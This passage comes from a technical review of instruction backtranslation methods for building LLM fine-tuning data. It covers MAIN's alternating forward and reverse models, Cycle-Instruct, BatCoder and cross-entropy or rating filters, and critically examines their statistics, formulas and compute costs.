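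However, the reverse model gets no direct signal about whether its instructions helped the forward model. Step 3 trains the forward model to work with whatever instructions it receives, and step 6 trains the reverse model to recover what people wrote. Xia and colleagues' reward would provide that signal by favoring instructions that make their responses easy to recover.

The first round also starts badly because the reverse model in step 1 is still the base model, which has had no training in writing instructions. It may well continue the response instead of writing the request that the response answers. The forward model's first epoch therefore probably includes many human responses paired with nearly irrelevant instructions. The seed pairs in the same set limit the damage, and by the second round the reverse model has trained on them too. Training the reverse model on the seed pairs first,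 as Li and colleagues do, would avoid the problem but would require an extra epoch.

### Weighting the synthetic pairs

Both training steps use a weighted sum of two losses. If L is the cross-entropy of a target given an input, the sums are

forward loss = α L(y|x̂) + (1 − α) L(y|x)

reverse loss = α L(x|ŷ) + (1 − α) L(x|y)

In each case, α is the weight on the pairs with a model-written input. Yang and colleagues recompute it at every step. For the forward model the rule is

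α = L(y|x̂) / (L(y|x̂) + L(y|x))

The weight on the synthetic pairs, α, increases as the model fits them worse. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on the synthetic pairs and 1.0 on the seed pairs. Then α is 2/3, and the combined loss is 2/3 × 2.0 + 1/3 × 1.0, or about 1.67, compared with 1.5 under equal weights. If the reverse model's instructions got worse and the synthetic loss rose to 4.0, α would rise to 0.8.

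Yang and colleagues worry that too much synthetic data adds noise and that too much seed data makes the model generalise poorly. They argue that tying the weight to the loss lets the model learn new patterns from the synthetic pairs while the seed pairs keep training stable. This assumes that a high loss means a pair has something new to teach. But the two loss terms have the same target response and differ only in the instruction. When the synthetic loss is higher, the model's instruction predicts the response less well than the human one does, most likely because it is vague or wrong, which is the kind of noise they hope to limit.

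An unusual but valid instruction could also raise the loss, and the rule treats both cases alike. Making the seed loss the numerator would reverse the effect and give α = 1/3 in the example. Yang and colleagues do not test that version.

The rule may matter less than it seems to. In a long response, the model can predict later tokens mostly from earlier ones, so a bad instruction raises the average loss only a little. Even in the four-token biscuit example, where the vaguer instruction raised the cross-entropy from 1.21 to 2.13, α would be only 0.64. For a response of several hundred words, it would probably stay close to one half.

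Yang and colleagues also tried fixing α at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. Higher values generally gave better results, but very high ones made training unstable and worsened results. They report a significant improvement from the changing α. Since a larger fixed weight usually helped, some of that improvement may come from the average weight the rule produces rather than from its response to the loss. A run with α fixed at that average would show whether it does, but they report neither the run nor the average.

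### How many rounds help

The alternation is inspired by expectation-maximization (EM), a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. EM uses the current model to estimate the hidden part, refits the model to the completed data, and repeats. In exact EM, no cycle can lower the probability of the observed data, because both steps improve the same quantity.

MAIN has no such quantity. Its two models have separate losses, the weights inside those losses keep changing, and half of the reverse model's inputs are responses that the forward model generated. It more closely resembles the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method that also trains two networks on each other's samples and has no such guarantee. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes how some translation researchers have based iterative back-translation on EM itself, but MAIN uses only EM's alternation.

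More rounds could therefore make things worse, and eventually they do. Yang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and measured the AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama-2-7B model after fine-tuning on the resulting data:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 50.11 | 55.72 | 58.20 | 55.89 | 55.60 | 54.41 | 54.29 | 54.52 |

The eight-point rise in win rate over the first three rounds is too large to be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The peak at exactly three rounds is less certain, because the win rate drops by 2.3 points in the fourth round and then barely moves. The true pattern could be a quick rise followed by a plateau. MAIN's headline result on the same benchmark also uses three rounds, so it slightly overstates the method's performance.

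The test doesn't show that the alternation caused the rise, because every extra round also gives both models another pass over the seed pairs, and one pass over 3,200 pairs at a low learning rate is very little training. A reverse model trained for three passes on the seed pairs alone might also have improved a good deal. Yang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overfitting as the loop reinforces poor patterns, but twenty passes over the same 3,200 pairs could cause overfitting without any loop.

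Better evidence for the alternation comes from a test on 1,000 web passages, in which GPT-4 compared MAIN's instructions with those of the four other methods. GPT-4 chose MAIN's in 61.7% to 81.6% of cases, depending on the method. The lowest figure was against Dog Instruct, which also rewrites the responses. The comparison with Humpback is the most relevant, because Humpback trains its reverse model on seed pairs without alternation. GPT-4 chose MAIN's instruction in 69.3% of those cases and Humpback's in 12.1%, and rated the rest as ties. Yang and colleagues say the baselines trained for a similar number of epochs, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap.

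The alternation also takes little compute. Three rounds take six epochs on a small dataset, and Yang and colleagues estimate that MAIN uses 5.3 GPU hours, compared with 5.0 for the baselines, which train a separate ranking model instead of a forward model.

### Cycle-Instruct's loop without pairs

Shen and colleagues apply the loop to unpaired text. They treat passages that contain a question mark as sources of instructions and the rest as sources of responses. A model then rewrites each instruction source as one clear question and polishes each response source into a fluent response without adding information.

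The rule predictably mislabels some text. "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" would count as a response because it has no question mark, and an answer that ends with "Does that help?" would count as an instruction. Such cases must be common in chat logs, one of the kinds of text they use.

From there, each round has four steps:

1. The forward model writes a response ŷ to every instruction x.
2. The reverse model trains to recover x from ŷ.
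3. The reverse model writes an instruction x̂ for every response y.
4. The forward model trains to recover y from x̂.

Step 2 reduces the first half of the cycle loss and step 4 reduces the second half. As in MAIN, each step trains only the model at the end of the round trip, and the target is always text from the original collection. Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. To get usable responses in the first step, Shen and colleagues put each instruction in a prompt that describes a conversation between a curious user and a helpful assistant, which the model can continue with an answer.

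The finished dataset combines the pairs from both halves of the loop, so every passage from the instruction side keeps its model-written response. These responses were only inputs inside the loop, but they become targets when a developer fine-tunes a new model on the dataset. Pairs with these responses make up about 13% of the WikiHow data, 38% of the Open Assistant data and half of the data from the other three collections. For these pairs, Cycle-Instruct loses the main advantage of backtranslation and produces ordinary synthetic data.

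The table gives the results after one round, before an optional pruning step. The medical scores are averages over eight medical and science subjects in MMLU. The other scores are averages over MMLU and three reasoning benchmarks. The seeded versions of backtranslation used 5%, 10% or 20% of the complete pairs, and the table shows the best of six. For the last column, GPT-4o mini supplied the missing halves where a collection had no ready-made pairs.

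| Source of text | Untuned model | Best seeded backtranslation | Cycle-Instruct | All complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Medical flashcards | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Open Assistant | 47.1 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow | 47.1 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

Cycle-Instruct beats the best seeded version on four of the five collections, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. On the medical data it is 0.2 points behind, although Shen and colleagues write that both their methods beat every backtranslation baseline there. The 0.2-point gap means little, since training on all the complete pairs scored lower than either.

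CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, has a large effect on these averages. The model trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 text scored 74.8 on it, up from 59.5 for the untuned model. This accounts for 3.8 points of the 6.1-point rise in its average. Gains on MMLU and the other two benchmarks were between two and four points each.

Further rounds helped mainly on Dolly, the collection with the most varied tasks, where the average rose from 51.1 to 52.6 and then 53.1. Most of this gain again came from CRASS. Alpaca-GPT4 gained 0.9 points over three rounds, and the others gained about half a point or less. Shen and colleagues think the first round already produces good enough text when the tasks are simple. Gains also shrank after the first extra round in earlier work on iterative back-translation for machine translation, according to Bathla and colleagues.

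### How far the method is seed-free

Cycle-Instruct needs no matched pairs, but people or models wrote most of its text as instruction data. For Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly and the medical collection, Shen and colleagues deleted one side of each complete pair. From 20,000 Alpaca-GPT4 pairs, for example, they kept the instructions from 10,000 and the responses from the other 10,000. No matched pairs remained, so the test is fair in that sense. But every instruction was already a clear request and every response a direct answer, which is far from what a web crawl provides.

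Deleting the partner from each pair may also remove less information than it appears to. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with blanked-out instructions suggests that 10,000 curated responses are valuable even without paired instructions. GPT-4 also wrote the responses in Alpaca-GPT4, so the models learn from a stronger model's output even though the method is supposed to need no external teacher.

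Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations to train chatbots. WikiHow is the only one of the five that wasn't written as instruction data, and even its articles are orderly answers to "how to" questions. WikiHow provides the best evidence that the method can work on raw text, with a gain of 1.0 point over the best seeded version. But Shen and colleagues don't name the model that rewrote the passages beforehand. If that model had already been instruction-tuned, human-written or synthetic pairs entered the process after all.

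A loop without pairs also needs models that can already do both tasks to some extent. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), one network explains formal certificates in English, and a second tries to recover each certificate from the explanation. Without supervised examples, the first network writes gibberish, the second learns nothing from it, and the loop collapses.

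Bathla and colleagues measured how few pairs are enough to prevent this in translation. They train one model in both directions, alternating one step on sentence pairs with four steps on back-translated text. For translation into Odia, a language in which their model had little ability, the first 100 pairs raised the score from 23.1 to 57.7, and 1,000 pairs raised it to 66.3. A modern base model is much better at English questions and answers than this one was at Odia, which is probably why Cycle-Instruct works without any initial pairs. For a language or subject that the base model handles poorly, writing a hundred pairs by hand would be an easy precaution.

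### Rewarding the model that writes the instruction

In dual learning, the model that starts the round trip also learns from the outcome, a step that MAIN and Cycle-Instruct leave out. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this step for translation and reports gains in both directions, though Bathla and colleagues point out that the model had already trained on large collections of sentence pairs.

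*BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to computer code, which is closer to instruction data because a plain-language description of a program resembles a request for it. The model writes eight descriptions of a piece of code and then tries to rebuild the code from each one. A program rates the structural similarity between the rebuilt code and the original from 0 to 1. This similarity is the reward for the rebuilding step. The reward for the description is the same similarity multiplied by a format score, which is 0 if the description is unusable, 0.5 if it contains redundant material and 1 if it is in the proper form.

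Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on problems in the programming language Ruby, none of which their three-billion-parameter model initially solved. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own descriptions, with the original code as the target, raised the success rate to 6.2%. This procedure is nearly the same as instruction backtranslation. The full method reached 10.6%. When they rewarded only the rebuilding step and left the description writer untrained, the rate was 1.9%.

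This suggests that a model can learn to write more useful inputs, and that plain backtranslation does not provide this benefit. But the test set has only 161 problems, so the three rates correspond to 10, 17 and 3 solved problems. On Python, where the seven-billion-parameter model was already strong, the full method raised the HumanEval score only from 81.7% to 83.5%.

Using the same reward for web text would be harder, because two good answers to one question may share little wording, whereas programs that do the same job often have a similar structure. The reward is also higher for inputs that reveal more of the target. A description of a program can be very detailed and still be good, but a reverse model trained this way on web text could learn to copy much of the article into the instruction, which users don't do. A language-model term like Xia and colleagues', weighted far above 0.005,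 might keep the instructions natural.

*SEIF* (2026) trains an instruction writer with almost the opposite incentive. A filter gives contradictory or invalid instructions a reward of zero. For other instructions, the reward is one minus the rate at which the current forward model satisfies them, so the reward is highest for instructions that the forward model fails most often. This produces difficult instructions, but no human-written responses for the forward model to recover.

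## Regenerating the response and ranking pairs by cross-entropy

MAIN's reverse model writes an instruction for each of about 502,000 web segments. Many of these candidate pairs are poor, so the mutual filter uses the forward model to choose among them.

Yang and colleagues assume that a well-matched instruction lets the forward model recover something close to the original response. They compare the two models to an encoder and a decoder. Their description of the filter has five steps:

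1. The reverse model writes an instruction Î for a web response R.
2. The forward model receives only Î and writes a regenerated response R̂.
3. The developer computes a cross-entropy between R̂ and R.
4. The developer sorts all the candidate pairs by this value, lowest first.
5. The developer keeps the first 16,800 pairs and adds the 3,200 seed pairs.

The filter keeps 16,800 pairs, or 3.3% of the pool, whereas Humpback's strictest rating threshold kept 8.3%. This number brings the total to 20,000, the size of every dataset in the paper's main comparison. Because the cutoff is set by dataset size and not by a standard of quality, whether a pair is kept can depend on how good the other pairs in the pool are.

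The reverse model samples only one instruction per segment, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. If that instruction is bad, the filter will probably discard the segment, even though another sample might have saved it. MAIN has 30 candidates for every place, so it can lose some good segments this way and still fill every place.

### What the formula could mean

With the symbols used above, the paper's formula for step 3 is

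cross-entropy(R̂, R) = −Σᵢ log p(R̂ | Î, R)

The formula is hard to interpret. The index i doesn't appear inside the sum, and the regenerated response is where one would expect the original. The original is among the inputs, although the method depends on the forward model not seeing it. The formula could stand for at least three different calculations.

One possibility is that the developer scores the original response under the forward model:

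forced score = −Σᵢ log p(Rᵢ | Î, R₁ … Rᵢ₋₁)

At each position, the forward model receives the instruction and the original tokens so far, and the developer looks up the probability the model gives to the next original token. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2019) uses the term "force-decode" for this operation in translation. This would explain why R is among the inputs, and R̂ could stand for the model's predictions at each position. The forward model's training reduces the same cross-entropy, both in MAIN and in the loop that Shen and colleagues use, so ordinary training software can compute it unchanged.

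Forced scoring needs no regenerated response, so it skips step 2. It involves no sampling once the instruction exists, so repeating it gives the same score. It measures how well the instruction and the earlier part of the response together predict the rest. This is a weaker test than recovering the response from the instruction alone. After one paragraph of an article about car burglaries, the forward model can use that paragraph to help predict the rest, even if the instruction never mentioned burglaries.

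A second possibility is closer to the paper's prose, in which the forward model really does write a new response and the developer compares it with the original token by token. Two finished texts don't have a cross-entropy, though, because cross-entropy needs probabilities. The developer would have to store the probabilities that the forward model computed while writing R̂, and look up the original token at each position:

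position-by-position score = −Σᵢ log p(Rᵢ | Î, R̂₁ … R̂ᵢ₋₁)

The only change from forced scoring is that the earlier tokens come from the regenerated response, but the effect is large. For the instruction "How long do the biscuits bake?" and the original response "About ten minutes.", forced scoring gave a mean cross-entropy of 1.21. Suppose the forward model now writes "Bake for about ten minutes.", which says the same thing equally well. The model still gives "About" a probability of 0.2 as the first token. After "Bake", it might give "ten" a probability of 0.01. It might give only 0.0001 to "minutes" after "Bake for", and the same to the full stop after "Bake for about". The mean rises to 6.16 only because "about ten minutes" starts two words later.

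*Aligned Cross Entropy for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem in translation systems that predict all the words at once and so can't adjust to the words already chosen. In its example, the target is "it tastes pretty good though", and the system's top predictions are "but", "it", "tastes", "delicious" and "so". Ordinary cross-entropy heavily penalises the first three predictions, even though "it" and "tastes" are correct words that appear one place late. The paper's method finds the best alignment between the target and the predictions before adding up the loss, with a penalty for skipping a word on either side. Training with this loss improved translations by an average of 5.2 BLEU.

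Alignment would fix the biscuit example but help much less with web articles, where two accurate accounts of the same subject can differ in order, emphasis and nearly all their wording.

Sampling also makes the position-by-position score noisy, because the score depends on which response the forward model draws. With the probabilities in the biscuit example, the model would begin with "About ten minutes" only 1.6% of the time, and any other beginning changes the score. A long match is very unlikely for a response of several hundred tokens, so the ranking would depend a good deal on chance. Averaging over several regenerated responses would reduce the noise but take several times as much compute, and it would still penalize different wording.

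The third possibility is to take the formula as printed. It would then give the forward model's cross-entropy on the regenerated response R̂, conditioned on both the instruction and the original response R. This value would be low when R̂ repeats parts of R, as intended, but also when R̂ is a bland response made of likely tokens, even if it barely resembles R. Sampling at a lower temperature would produce likelier tokens and improve almost every score. The forward model also wasn't trained on inputs that already contain a response.

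Forced scoring seems the most likely of the three, because it is the easiest to run and the only one that gives a stable ranking. But the paper's description of generating synthetic responses is evidence against it, and the text is inconclusive. Anyone reproducing the filter should first check the scoring function in the paper's code repository, since the filter would keep quite different pairs under each of the three calculations.

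### Two precedents, with and without regeneration

Forced scoring has a good record in translation. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, used it to select sentence pairs from a German-English web crawl of a billion English words. The crawl already supplied both sentences of each pair, so he had nothing to regenerate. He trained one translation model in each direction on a million clean pairs, and scored each crawled pair (x, y) by

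|H(y|x) − H(x|y)| + ½ (H(y|x) + H(x|y))

where H is the cross-entropy per word and a low score is good. If both models give a pair a cross-entropy of 2, the score is 2. If one gives 1 and the other 3, the average is still 2, but the disagreement adds another 2 and the score is 4.

A German-to-English system trained on the highest-ranked 100 million words reached 30.2 BLEU on news text from 2017. Randomly chosen pairs in the right languages gave 23.3, and Junczys-Dowmunt's clean training data gave 29.0. Removing the difference term from the ranking lowered BLEU to 29.3, and removing the average lowered it to 27.4.

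Despite its name, the mutual filter scores pairs in only one direction. The reverse model generates the instruction but isn't used to score it. Adding Junczys-Dowmunt's difference term would make little sense, because it assumes that each side of a pair is about equally predictable from the other. That is roughly true of a sentence and its translation, but not of a one-line instruction and a long article.

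His seven-point gain over random choice is also a poor guide to how much filtering could help in MAIN. The crawl was full of mismatched text, and a simple language check removed nearly 70% of the pairs before any scoring. In MAIN's pool, the reverse model generated each instruction from its response, so gross mismatches should be much rarer, leaving less for a filter to remove.

In an optional last step of Cycle-Instruct, Shen and colleagues pass the model-written side of each pair through the opposite model to rebuild the human-written side. They then embed the original and rebuilt texts with an untuned Llama 3 model and measure the distance between the embeddings. Embeddings reflect meaning more than word order, so "Bake for about ten minutes" should be close to "About ten minutes". This avoids the main weakness of a position-by-position comparison.

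They also cluster the original texts by meaning, into 200 groups by default, and drop the worst 5% of each group, so that the filter doesn't remove a whole subject or format just because it is hard to rebuild. MAIN ranks the entire pool in one list, so if one kind of web page is unusually predictable, it can take up a large part of the 16,800 places.

This mild pruning had small effects. Shen and colleagues' average rose from 53.2 to 54.2 on the Alpaca-GPT4 text, and about two thirds of that rise came from the counterfactual reasoning test, which had also contributed the most to their earlier gains. The average rose from 63.0 to 63.6 on the medical text and fell from 51.1 to 51.0 on Dolly.

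A developer can also compare instructions instead of responses. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model infers a question from an answer, then decides whether the inferred and original questions are equivalent. Questions are short and their meaning is easy to compare, so differences in wording or length don't cause problems. But the check gives only a yes or no, so it couldn't rank half a million pairs. It also needs an original question, which a web page doesn't have.

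### How length changes the ranking

The formula in MAIN sums the log probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. Junczys-Dowmunt divides by the number of words, and training software usually reports the mean per token unless the developer asks for a sum. This choice can affect the ranking more than the quality of the instructions does.

This example uses three invented candidate pairs with teacher-forced scores. Pair A is a short recipe with an instruction that asks for it. Pair B is an article with a reasonable instruction. Pair C is a cookie notice, and the reverse model's instruction asks for an explanation of how a website uses cookies. Scores are in nats, the unit for negative natural logarithms of probabilities.

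| Pair | Tokens | Mean per token (nats) | Sum (nats) | Place by mean | Place by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recipe | 50 | 1.2 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| B, article | 400 | 0.9 | 360 | 2 | 3 |
| C, cookie notice | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who keeps two of the three pairs will keep the notice and the recipe when ranking by summed cross-entropy, but the notice and the article when ranking by mean cross-entropy.

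Ranking by the sum heavily penalises long responses. To tie with the recipe, the article would need a mean of 0.15 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 1.16. A model rarely predicts a whole article that well unless it has memorised the text. In a pool like Humpback's, the longest segments are five times as long as the shortest, so one of the longest would rank ahead of one of the shortest only if its mean were less than a fifth as large. Means seldom differ that much, so keeping the lowest 3.3% by sum would come close to keeping the shortest 3.3%. If MAIN's filter works this way, its effect may have little to do with alignment. Comparing the average length of the kept responses with that of the whole pool would show whether it works this way.

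The mean has a milder bias in the other direction, because later tokens are easier to predict. Suppose the first 50 tokens of the article average 1.6 nats and the other 350 average 0.8. The overall mean is then 0.9, as in the table, but the article's first 50 tokens are harder to predict than the recipe, which is the same length.

The mean also dilutes the effect of the instruction, which the filter should measure. Suppose a vaguer instruction adds 30 nats to the total cross-entropy of either response, because the forward model has to infer the subject from the opening words. The recipe's mean rises from 1.2 to 1.8, while the article's rises only from 0.9 to 0.975. A long response can therefore score well with a bad instruction. The sum rises by the same 30 nats for both pairs, but differences in length affect it much more. Scoring only the first 50 or 100 tokens of each response would be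 a simple compromise, since length would no longer matter and the instruction has most of its effect there. None of the work on instruction data described here tests this.

The cookie notice ranks first under both rules. Cookie notices vary little between sites, so a model trained on web text can predict the rest of one from its first few words, given almost any instruction. Junczys-Dowmunt had the same problem with selected pairs that included strings of dates and rows of punctuation, which matched well but were useless. He added a second score that compared a sentence's probability under a model of news text with its probability under a model of the crawl, which raised the result from 30.2 to 31.0 BLEU.

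The equivalent for instruction data would be to compare each response's cross-entropy with and without the instruction, as IFD does. The mutual filter doesn't do this, so a low cross-entropy can mean that the instruction fits well or only that the response is easy to predict.

### What the filter adds

Yang and colleagues tested the filter by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on three datasets of 20,000 pairs each. The same reverse model wrote the instructions in all three, and only the method for choosing pairs differed. The rating filter has a model grade each pair, much as Humpback does.

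IFEval produces four scores: a prompt score and a condition score, each in a strict and a loose version. The prompt score counts an answer only if it meets every condition in its prompt, while the condition score counts each condition separately. The loose versions ignore superficial faults such as an extra opening line. The paper's IFEval table swaps two column labels relative to its main results, and the columns here follow the main results.

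| Filter | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval prompts, strict | IFEval prompts, loose | IFEval conditions, strict | IFEval conditions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.40 | 19.41 | 23.11 | 29.74 | 34.17 |
| Rating | 55.26 | 17.63 | 20.21 | 29.11 | 33.72 |
| Mutual | 58.20 | 20.22 | 23.36 | 31.17 | 35.37 |

The mutual filter is best in every column, but the margins are small. On AlpacaEval it scores 1.8 points higher than using no filter, which is 14 or 15 of the 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval would run from about −3 to +6.6. The 2.9-point lead over the rating filter is little more than one standard error.

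This treatment somewhat overstates the noise, because both models answered the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model will often suit the other, so part of the noise cancels when their scores are compared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference question by question for this reason. Yang and colleagues don't give results by prompt, but for the 1.8-point gap to be about two standard errors, the models' outcomes could differ on only about 55 prompts (7%), with the filtered model winning about 35 of these and the unfiltered model 20. The two models share only their seed pairs and a fraction of their web pairs, so they probably differ on far more prompts.

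Generating several answers to each prompt would make small gains easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions, where a question-by-question comparison has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces this to 1 or 2 points. With 805 prompts, the same reduction would bring the error below one point, making a real gain of 1.8 points detectable.

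Even that would leave out the variation between training runs. A different random choice of unfiltered pairs, or a different training order, could easily change a win rate by a point or two. For scale, the win rate was 55.89 with the filter and four training rounds, lower than the 56.40 with no filter and three rounds.

The four IFEval scores agree with the AlpacaEval result, which adds some support. But all four are computed from the same set of answers, so they aren't independent confirmations, and the 0.81-point lead on the strict prompt score is about four prompts out of 541.

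Most of MAIN's advantage over earlier methods therefore doesn't depend on the filter. Dog Instruct, the strongest of them on AlpacaEval with this model, had a win rate of 52.35. MAIN leads it by 4.05 points without a filter and by 5.85 with one, a difference of 1.8 points. The filter may well help a little, but the ablation isn't enough to establish that.

Yang and colleagues attribute the filter's results to the removal of misaligned pairs and a preference for coherent ones. They report that the filter raised MMLU scores by 2.8 points in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and by 0.5 points in the social sciences. Their explanation could account for this difference, since a technical question usually has one right answer, which makes a mismatched pair wrong, while a loosely related passage may still be a passable answer to a social question.

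The pattern is uncertain, though. Each of these subject groups has about 3,000 questions, so a difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The STEM gain is roughly twice that, and the social science gain could be zero. The two gains differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the filter may not favour technical subjects. A question-by-question comparison would reduce these errors too. The filter may also change which subjects the training data covers. If technical explanations are more predictable than opinion pieces, a low cut-off would select more of them, and the model could improve at STEM without any change in alignment.

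### The cost of scoring the pool

The estimate of 5.3 GPU-hours for MAIN, against 5.0 for earlier methods, almost certainly excludes processing the web pool. Yang and colleagues mention only training on seed data and the accompanying generation when they explain the estimate. They also list the earlier methods as needing no inference (running a trained model to process or write text). But Humpback has to generate an instruction for every web segment and then rate every pair, so the comparison can only cover training the models.

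A rough calculation supports this. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use a standard rule for the number of arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and training it takes about 6N. Suppose that an average candidate pair has a 400-token response and a 50-token instruction, which is about the size of Humpback's pairs. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the main stages then come to:

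| Stage | Tokens (millions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training both models, six epochs | 12 | 0.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Writing 502,000 instructions | 226 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Forced scoring of 502,000 pairs | 226 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Final fine-tuning, two epochs on 20,000 pairs | 18 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Yang and colleagues used Nvidia A100 GPUs, which can perform at most about 312 trillion floating-point operations a second. One GPU could therefore perform at most 6.0 × 10¹⁸ operations in 5.3 hours. Writing the instructions and scoring the pairs would exceed that, at 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, even without any training. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, those two stages would take about 14 GPU-hours.

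If the forward model also has to regenerate every response, the number of operations stays about the same, because it generates 400 tokens instead of processing existing ones. This would still take longer, since a model can process a whole passage in parallel but must generate tokens one at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently.

Fourteen GPU-hours is little for a laboratory, but it is a large share of the compute this method uses. Without the filter, a developer would need instructions for only 16,800 segments instead of all 502,000. By the same estimates, the filter makes the procedure take between five and six times as much compute. The operations the filter uses would be enough to write instructions for another 140,000 random segments and train on them for two epochs. The ablation holds the number of pairs fixed, so it doesn't show whether filtering or training on these extra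 pairs would give the better model.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) likewise counts one pass through the model per candidate in the compute needed for any selection by perplexity. Random selection takes almost no compute and is often hard to beat. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples chosen for each of seven tasks from a pool of 200,000. Random selection gave an average score of 40.9, compared with 39.4 for examples from the middle of the perplexity range and 34.2 for those with the highest perplexity.

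When the pool grew to 5.8 million, making selection much stricter, random selection barely changed, at 40.7, while the two perplexity rules fell to 38.9 and 30.4. A larger pool helps only if examples with more extreme scores are still better, and flaws in the score matter most at that extreme. Ivison and colleagues didn't test a rule that keeps the lowest perplexity, which is closer to what MAIN does. If the most predictable web text is mostly notices and boilerplate, enlarging MAIN's pool while keeping 16,800 pairs could make the final dataset worse.

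## Other tests for keeping or dropping a pair

The cross-entropy in MAIN's filter depends on a response's length and wording as well as its fit with the instruction. Other researchers have required an exact match, measured a distance in meaning or asked a model for a verdict. Their tests vary in strictness, keeping from 8% to 95% of candidates where the share is known.

### Exact match on short answers

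Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, wanted more training data for systems that answer a question by copying a few words from a passage. They generated it in four steps:

1. An extraction model picks a likely answer in a passage.
2. A question model writes a question for that answer.
3. An answering model receives the passage and the question, and picks its own answer.
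4. The developer keeps the question only if the two answers are identical.

In their example, the passage describes Boston playing in the first modern World Series, in 1903. The extraction model picks "1903", the question model writes "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the answering model also picks "1903".

All three models learn from human-labelled examples. Alberti and colleagues trained one set of models on SQuAD2, which contains questions annotators wrote about Wikipedia passages, and another on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. They ran both sets on 8 million unlabelled passages of 512 tokens. The match test kept 2.4 million questions (30%) from the SQuAD2 models and 3.2 million (40%) from the Natural Questions models.

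They trained an answering system on these questions before training it on human-written ones. They also added unanswerable questions, made by pairing a question with a different part of the same Wikipedia page. On SQuAD2, the system's share of exactly right answers rose from 80.0% to 82.0%. With a stronger question model and 50 million examples, a stronger system reached 85.2%, and six such systems combined reached 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for people.

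These gains come from the whole procedure, but the match test itself helped. When Alberti and colleagues left it out, the resulting models did consistently worse.

The test is rough, though. In a manual check, 39% of 46 examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that failed. If these samples are typical, about a quarter of the generated questions were correct before filtering, and the test rejected 40% to 50% of those. The filtered data was useful even though most of it was still wrong.

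Alberti and colleagues sketch a possible explanation, which they adapt from a 2005 theory by Balcan and Blum about learning from labelled and unlabelled data. Let θ stand for the answering model's parameters. L(θ) is the log probability that the model gives to the human-labelled answers, and β(θ) is the average log probability that it gives to the answers in the synthetic examples. Training then approximates this problem:

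maximise L(θ) subject to β(θ) ≥ γ

Many parameter settings fit limited human data. The constraint rules out those that do badly on the synthetic examples, so the developer needs fewer human examples to find a good setting among the rest. The developer can choose the minimum level γ by testing on held-out data. Training on the synthetic examples first and then on the human ones is a simple way to get both a high β and a high L.

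The argument requires that good settings also satisfy the constraint, which happens only if a significant share of the synthetic examples is correct. The match test raises that share. But the sketch doesn't establish how large the share has to be, and it would equally support any other filter that raised it by as much. Alberti and colleagues call this part of the paper "intentionally rather speculative".

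Exact match works here because the answers are short and the answering model can see the passage. Extracted answers have at most 32 tokens, and a 512-token passage contains only about 16,000 spans of that length or less. In instruction backtranslation, the forward model has to write the whole response from the instruction alone. Even if it reproduced each token of a 400-token response with a probability of 0.99, far better than models manage on ordinary web text, it would reproduce the whole response only 1.8% of the time. Most responses that passed exact match would probably be standard or memorised text, such as licence terms. A filter for long responses therefore has to allow for differences in wording.

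### Rating a pair without regenerating the response

Li and colleagues don't regenerate anything. They give a model the instruction and the web response, and ask for a brief reason followed by a score from 1 to 5. In shortened form, the scale is:

- **1:** The answer is incomplete, vague or off topic, or contains personal experience, promotional text or navigation text.
- **2:** It covers most of the request but doesn't address it directly.
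- **3:** It is complete and helpful but reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page.
- **4:** It reads like an AI assistant's answer and is complete and well organised, with minor room for improvement.
- **5:** It is a perfect answer from an AI assistant, with no irrelevant sentences.

A rating can catch faults that a round trip misses. A cookie notice may get a very low cross-entropy because it is easy to predict, but a competent rater should give it a 1.

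Most of the scale, however, is about the response. The main difference between a 3 and a 4 is whether the text sounds like an assistant, so a helpful page in its author's own voice should fail even if the instruction fits it perfectly. The scale doesn't directly penalise a vague instruction, so a well-written article could score 5 with one that thousands of other articles would also satisfy.

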